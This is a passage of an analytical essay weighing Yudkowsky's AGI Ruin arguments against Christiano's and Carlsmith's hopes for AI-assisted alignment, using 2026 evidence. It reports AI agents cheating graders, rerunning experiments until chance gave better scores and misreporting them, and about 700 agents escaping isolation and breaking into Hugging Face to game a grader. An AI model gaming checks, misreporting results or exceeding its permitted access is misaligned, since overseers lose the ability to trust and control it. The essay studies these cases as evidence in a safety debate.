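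Yudkowsky and Soares press this point in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They expect a real solution to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made only a little progress in seventy years. They also think researchers would be very unlikely to tell correct solutions from mistakes or traps. Noticing a flaw doesn't help much, they argue, because developers can keep asking the AI for new proposals until they get one too complicated for them to find its flaws. They add that the field already fails to tell good plans from bad ones, even when all the plans come from people who aren't trying to fool anyone and there are years to think them over.

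Some invented numbers show why easy checking may not be enough. Say that one proposal in a hundred is sound, and that reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and only 5% of the unsound ones. Most reviewers would be proud of that record. Yet the share of accepted proposals that are sound is

0.9 / (0.9 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

Asking the AI for ten thousand more proposals does not change the share of accepted proposals that are good. To raise that share to 90%, the reviewers would have to cut their false acceptances from one in twenty to one in a thousand. An AI that learns what the reviewers like will make false acceptances more common. Christiano lists this among the known difficulties, saying that an AI trained on human judgments will eventually learn to reproduce human errors. He also says that disagreement 19 is not part of his central plan for alignment.

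Carlsmith answers by sorting research according to how people evaluate it. Some work improves a number, such as how often a model cheats. Some resembles ordinary experimental science, where a theory makes predictions, further experiments test them, and people have a good record of telling right from wrong. The rest is conceptual, like philosophy or forecasting, and people can only think and argue about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work and much less so about the conceptual work. He would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to test ways of supervising AI on questions that experiments cannot answer. He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build the first automated expert without a major conceptual advance that they cannot test. Yudkowsky would presumably say that the advances that matter are conceptual ones that people cannot test.

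Yudkowsky put the difficulty to another researcher as a thought experiment. In it, the Open Philanthropy foundation, which he thinks was badly wrong about when AGI would arrive, tries in 2020 to train an AI to tell it that it is wrong. The foundation has only its own writings and approval to train the AI on, and its judges keep giving the prize to whoever reassures them. Yudkowsky asked how the foundation would end up with an AI whose opinions are better than its own.

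The researcher replied by proposing a chain of imitations. An AI first learns to imitate a top expert working for three months. Copies of it then build and check an imitation of the same expert working for six months, and copies of that build a twelve-month version. The chain continues in steps small enough for the previous imitations to supervise. Twelve doublings turn three months into about a thousand years of work. If each step has a 98% chance of preserving the expert's good intentions, the whole chain succeeds about 78% of the time. At 90% a step, it succeeds about 28% of the time. Yudkowsky objected to the first step. He did not think anyone could train a convincing imitation of him without it becoming dangerous, because a mind at that level starts to reflect on itself. The researcher accepted that this might happen by default, and that most of the problem was keeping the early imitations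 from merely pretending to be aligned.

A contributor to the online discussion *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* answered this pessimism about checking by arguing that if institutions could not judge human safety research even with plenty of time, a long pause in AI development would fail too. Yudkowsky more or less agrees. He wants a halt so that people can first make themselves smarter, and in the comment on the review he advised humanity to "back off and augment".

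### Emulations of good researchers

One way to get smarter researchers is whole-brain emulation, in which a computer reproduces a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as they do. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders thought as of early 2024 that people should stop attempting alignment at their present level of ability, enhance themselves through emulation or something similar, and leave the problem to their smarter successors. Bensinger's version of the plan, described earlier, begins with an AGI that helps to build the emulations, but a more limited AI might be enough for that task.

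Carlsmith mentions that AI could speed up several parts of the work, including brain scanning, animal experiments and mapping the connections between neurons. Tracing neurons through millions of microscope images looks like a job for a narrow program as harmless as AlphaFold. But working out which details of a neuron matter, and designing the experiments to find out, looks much more like general science. People could check some of the results by comparing an emulated animal with the living one. Nobody in this debate has broken the project down far enough to say whether passively safe AI would be enough for all of it.

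The emulations themselves would not be passively safe, since thousands of brilliant people running at high speed could do enormous damage if they chose to. They are attractive because they might start with human values, which nobody knows how to give an AI. They would still have to end the acute risk period, either by solving alignment or by keeping watch on every AI project. Keeping watch would require somebody's permission or a good deal of force. Carlsmith supports careful work on emulation but worries that, if AI is advancing fast, emulation would require a longer pause than the world will agree to. MIRI would have trouble dismissing this candidate in principle, since its leaders want the same result, but weak AI may not be able to bring it about soon enough.

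### An AI that only proves theorems

Of the three, a theorem-prover is the most plausibly passively safe. Ngo suggested training it by having one system set problems for another to solve, and he expected it to get far beyond human level without acquiring goals in the outside world. In the transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky was less sure. He said that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller results on the way to larger ones, and that its skills overlap somewhat with those used in making tools and handling other people. But he thought a machine might be able to prove theorems using a large store of shallow patterns and a separate search procedure that never reflects on itself.

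He did not think this carried over to science. A computer can't check a scientific result the way it checks a proof, so people have to understand and judge the result. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world, which requires the AI to model that world, and to design experiments, which requires it to plan actions for their consequences. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had not built or run would be safer than one doing active science, but he could not think of a pivotal act that needed only that kind of analysis.

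Five years later, AI can prove very hard theorems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Christiano is right, at least in mathematics, that people can verify what they could not have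 produced.

The proof concerns prime numbers. It gave nobody a way to end the acute risk period, and it is hard to see how it could. It is also weak evidence about whether a shallow specialist would have been enough, because Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and converses. Yudkowsky's judgement that superhuman theorem-proving would not by itself save the world has held up so far.

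Some theorems are more useful than the Riemann hypothesis. A prover could show that an operating system has no security holes of a specified kind, which would help with the defences that Carlsmith wants. It could not show that an AI is aligned until somebody defined alignment mathematically. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and a computer cannot check whether a proposed one captures what people intended.

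## Where the two sides part, and the evidence up to 2026

Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano set out most of their positions in 2021 and 2022, when no AI could carry out a research project. AI has since begun to do some of the work they were arguing about, so part of the dispute can now be checked.

In 2026 an online reviewer, who is not an alignment researcher, went through *AGI Ruin* item by item and compared it with Christiano's reply. The reviewer still agreed with most of the list but concluded that the previous four years of progress had matched Christiano's views better. Christiano had expected developers to train AI on many short tasks and people to use it as a collaborator on larger projects, which is roughly how AI spread through software engineering. The reviewer also complained that much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on phrases like "sufficiently powerful", which makes it hard to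 tell whether any existing system is evidence for or against it.

Several commenters objected that current models can't test claims about far stronger ones. One compared the danger to a curve that stays at zero until ability passes a threshold and then climbs. If ability starts fifty units below the threshold and grows by one unit a month, people will see four years of harmless systems, and safety methods will appear to work throughout. Both sides predict the same four years, which is a good reason not to count harmless models against Yudkowsky, though they can't count in his favour either.

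Another commenter thought the reviewer had flattered Christiano, who had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to this commenter, Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own definition, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This estimate matters more than the bet because his gradual route depends on having those years.

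### Whether AI becomes useful for safety before it becomes dangerous

Christiano and Carlsmith expect AI to do a large share of safety research while it still cannot overthrow anyone. Yudkowsky expects it to become lethal before it can do that much.

One participant in the discussion of the review said that published results on automating safety research were already stronger than those on automating work that makes AI more capable. Safety experiments often need less computing power, so AI agents can make more attempts. Another participant replied that such results were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

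Two papers were at issue. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed methods of red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, that beat more than thirty earlier methods, mostly by recombining them. The other paper, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, is closer to alignment itself. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are, and the experiment imitates this with a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The teacher labels examples, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, and gets many of them wrong. The problem is to train the student on these faulty labels so that it performs as well as if the labels had been correct. The score is the share of the gap recovered:

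(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time. A score of 0.23 then means the student is right about 65% of the time, and a score of 0.97 means it is right about 79% of the time.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents started from different research directions and shared their findings on a forum. The run cost about $18,000. The researchers also found that checking the agents' ideas was much quicker than inventing them, as Christiano would have predicted.

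The agents also cheated. On a coding test, for example, they ran the programs to see which ones worked instead of training the student to judge them. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. The best method carried over to new mathematics and coding data, but another carried over only to mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly. So far, the strong result applies only to small models and a problem that can be scored automatically.

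In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, revealing private information and telling users what they want to hear. The agents tried each method on a small model for about half an hour and received scores on several public benchmarks. Anthropic reported that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

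Experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method outscored theirs on all seven. But the humans could not see a score and try again, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also found that agents did no better when they started from a human's idea than when they chose their own.

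One of the experiments looks like one link in the chain that Christiano and Carlsmith hope for. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. On these tests, then, the weaker model did much of what Anthropic's own process does for the stronger one. Anthropic did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

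All of this research improves a number, and Carlsmith expects that kind to be the easiest to automate. AI does worse at open-ended work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a test of six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem if they are supposed to review research. These weaknesses may not last. A month earlier the two leading models had averaged 65% in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), so if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's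 best score rose 17 points.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each given 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then presented the results misleadingly. These results are mildly reassuring about explosive self-improvement, since the models could not yet do a whole AI research project well, but they are discouraging for anyone who hoped to give such models the parts of alignment research that have no automatic score.

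Meanwhile, useful systems have begun to cause harm. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

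Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to make the automatic grader pass them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others, and the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

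Strictly speaking, these agents were not passively safe, and nobody could have used them to end the acute risk period. On that reading, AI became dangerous before it became capable enough to end that period, as item 7 says. A critic could fairly answer that this reading sets too low a bar for danger, since Yudkowsky is worried about extinction and this was a break-in. The agents were far from able to disempower humanity, so the incident supports the literal wording of item 7 but does not rule out Carlsmith's sweet spot.

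A better test of usefulness would give agents an alignment problem that has no automatic score but whose answer a few outside researchers already know. Judges who didn't know the answer would try to pick out the sound work. If they usually succeeded, Christiano's case would be much stronger. Measuring how far such an AI is from being able to take over is harder, because a developer can find out for certain only by passing that point. One commenter on the review pointed out that Anthropic's tests for misalignment rely on models being unable to cover it up, and thought this assurance was weakening with each release.

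### Whether useful ability can rise without dangerous ability

The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment pooled their findings on a forum that the researchers had built. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much the same on a forum they had built themselves. Yudkowsky describes this overlap between wanted and unwanted abilities in item 8. Christiano expects the two to be separate enough for research ability to advance faster than the unwanted abilities.

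The reviewer thought item 8 had "just turned out to be wrong" in the respect that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on practice environments that reward a model for succeeding in particular fields, and the skills they pay for improve much faster than the rest. Some of those skills would help with alignment, such as catching models that cheat or checking whether a model has accurately described its actions.

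A commenter replied that Yudkowsky never denied that narrow skill is possible, and that item 8 is about AI that can do enough useful work to matter. The commenter added that people worried about AI should not want it to get better at software engineering, the reviewer's own example, because AI research depends on that skill. The commenter also argued that companies can push a model only a little ahead in one field, and that models trained as software engineers also become good lawyers.

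The reviewer asked why companies don't then train on mathematics alone, where practice material is easy to produce, and wait for the gains to appear in law. The commenter guessed that a model trained so narrowly would overfit and stop improving even at mathematics. A third participant leaned towards the reviewer. This person had slightly lengthened their forecasts because OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had generalised so little beyond their training, and expected that the best way to improve a model's mathematics would be to train it on more mathematics. The commenter agreed with that. The remaining disagreement was about scale. The commenter held that training choices explain the differences between models of one generation, while each new generation gets better at nearly everything.

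Benchmark scores fit that description fairly well. On Epoch's combined index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Fable led on software engineering alone, 167 to 164, although Astra set a record in mathematics. Astra was four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the combined index. So specialisation can change which model is ahead, but here it had a smaller effect than one step of general progress. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was just as lopsided. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it first across eleven fields and called it bad at software engineering.

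Christiano needs a wider gap than this, and between different skills, with alignment research on one side and breaking into computers and manipulating people on the other. Red-teaming is a discouraging case, because a better way to test a model's defences is also a better way to defeat them. The commenter also pointed out that companies can most easily train skills whose results a machine can check. Much AI research has such results, but the most important alignment research may not, so the gap could open in the wrong direction. The weak-to-strong experiment is some evidence against this, since it used a score to measure progress on at least one alignment problem.

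An AI company could test item 8 by training two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one mainly on alignment research and the other on a general mixture. If the first copy became much better than the second at alignment but stayed level with it at hacking and persuasion, item 8 would look too strong. The reviewer suspected that companies had already measured how much training in one field helps in others. If so, they have said little about it publicly. Outsiders could run a cruder test with the benchmark that Kan and colleagues use, which has separate tasks for alignment, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Scores over several releases would show whether the three rise together.

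### Whether governments and companies can stop the race themselves

Yudkowsky argues in item 4 that restraint by developers only causes delay unless progress stops worldwide, while Christiano and Critch put more hope in ordinary politics.

By 2025 Yudkowsky was campaigning for that worldwide stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares call for an international treaty to monitor all powerful AI chips. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored. They would also ban the publication of research into more efficient AI, and they want signatories to be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by force if everything else fails.

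The treaty needs no AI, so it falls outside item 7's third condition and doesn't contradict the item. It is in some tension with item 4. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that monitoring strict enough to work was politically infeasible, and the treaty requires monitoring about that strict. The reviewer allows that he may simply think an unlikely treaty is a better bet than an unlikely technical solution, but argues that governments could hold AI back for much longer than two years if they were serious. Training the best models takes more and more computing power, and building and running them takes the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people.

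A commenter defended item 4 by saying that a treaty would help drastically but that somebody in a small country would eventually have enough chips. How soon depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose, using invented figures, that a world-destroying AI takes 100,000 of those 2024 chips to train, and that better methods halve the number every year. Eight chips would be enough after nearly fourteen years. If the ban on research slowed the halving to once every four years, it would take about 54 years. If AI-driven research continued in secret and halved the number every three months, the treaty would delay this by less than three and a half years. Yudkowsky and Soares are right to want a ban on research as well as control of the chips, though it must be much easier to count chips than to find out what research people are doing.

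People inside the industry have asked for milder measures. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

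In the same essay Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its December response that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of a six-week delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which does not bind other developers. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but it is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that one careful developer can change very little by holding back. It is much weaker evidence about a rule that binds every developer at once, which is what Christiano and Critch have in mind.

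Such a rule has powerful opponents. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves. Companies that try to coordinate without a law risk antitrust suits. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. As one commenter on the review observed, many prominent researchers accept that the danger is real, but MIRI's treaty campaign also has to persuade them that an indefinite worldwide stop is better than trying hard at alignment.

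A binding American law would be the first real test of the political route, and an agreement that included China would be a much harder one. Either would have to hold even when a large developer or a state had a strong reason to break it. Item 4 would still apply if the rules only slowed the leading developers while cheaper methods let more and more groups build the same AI.
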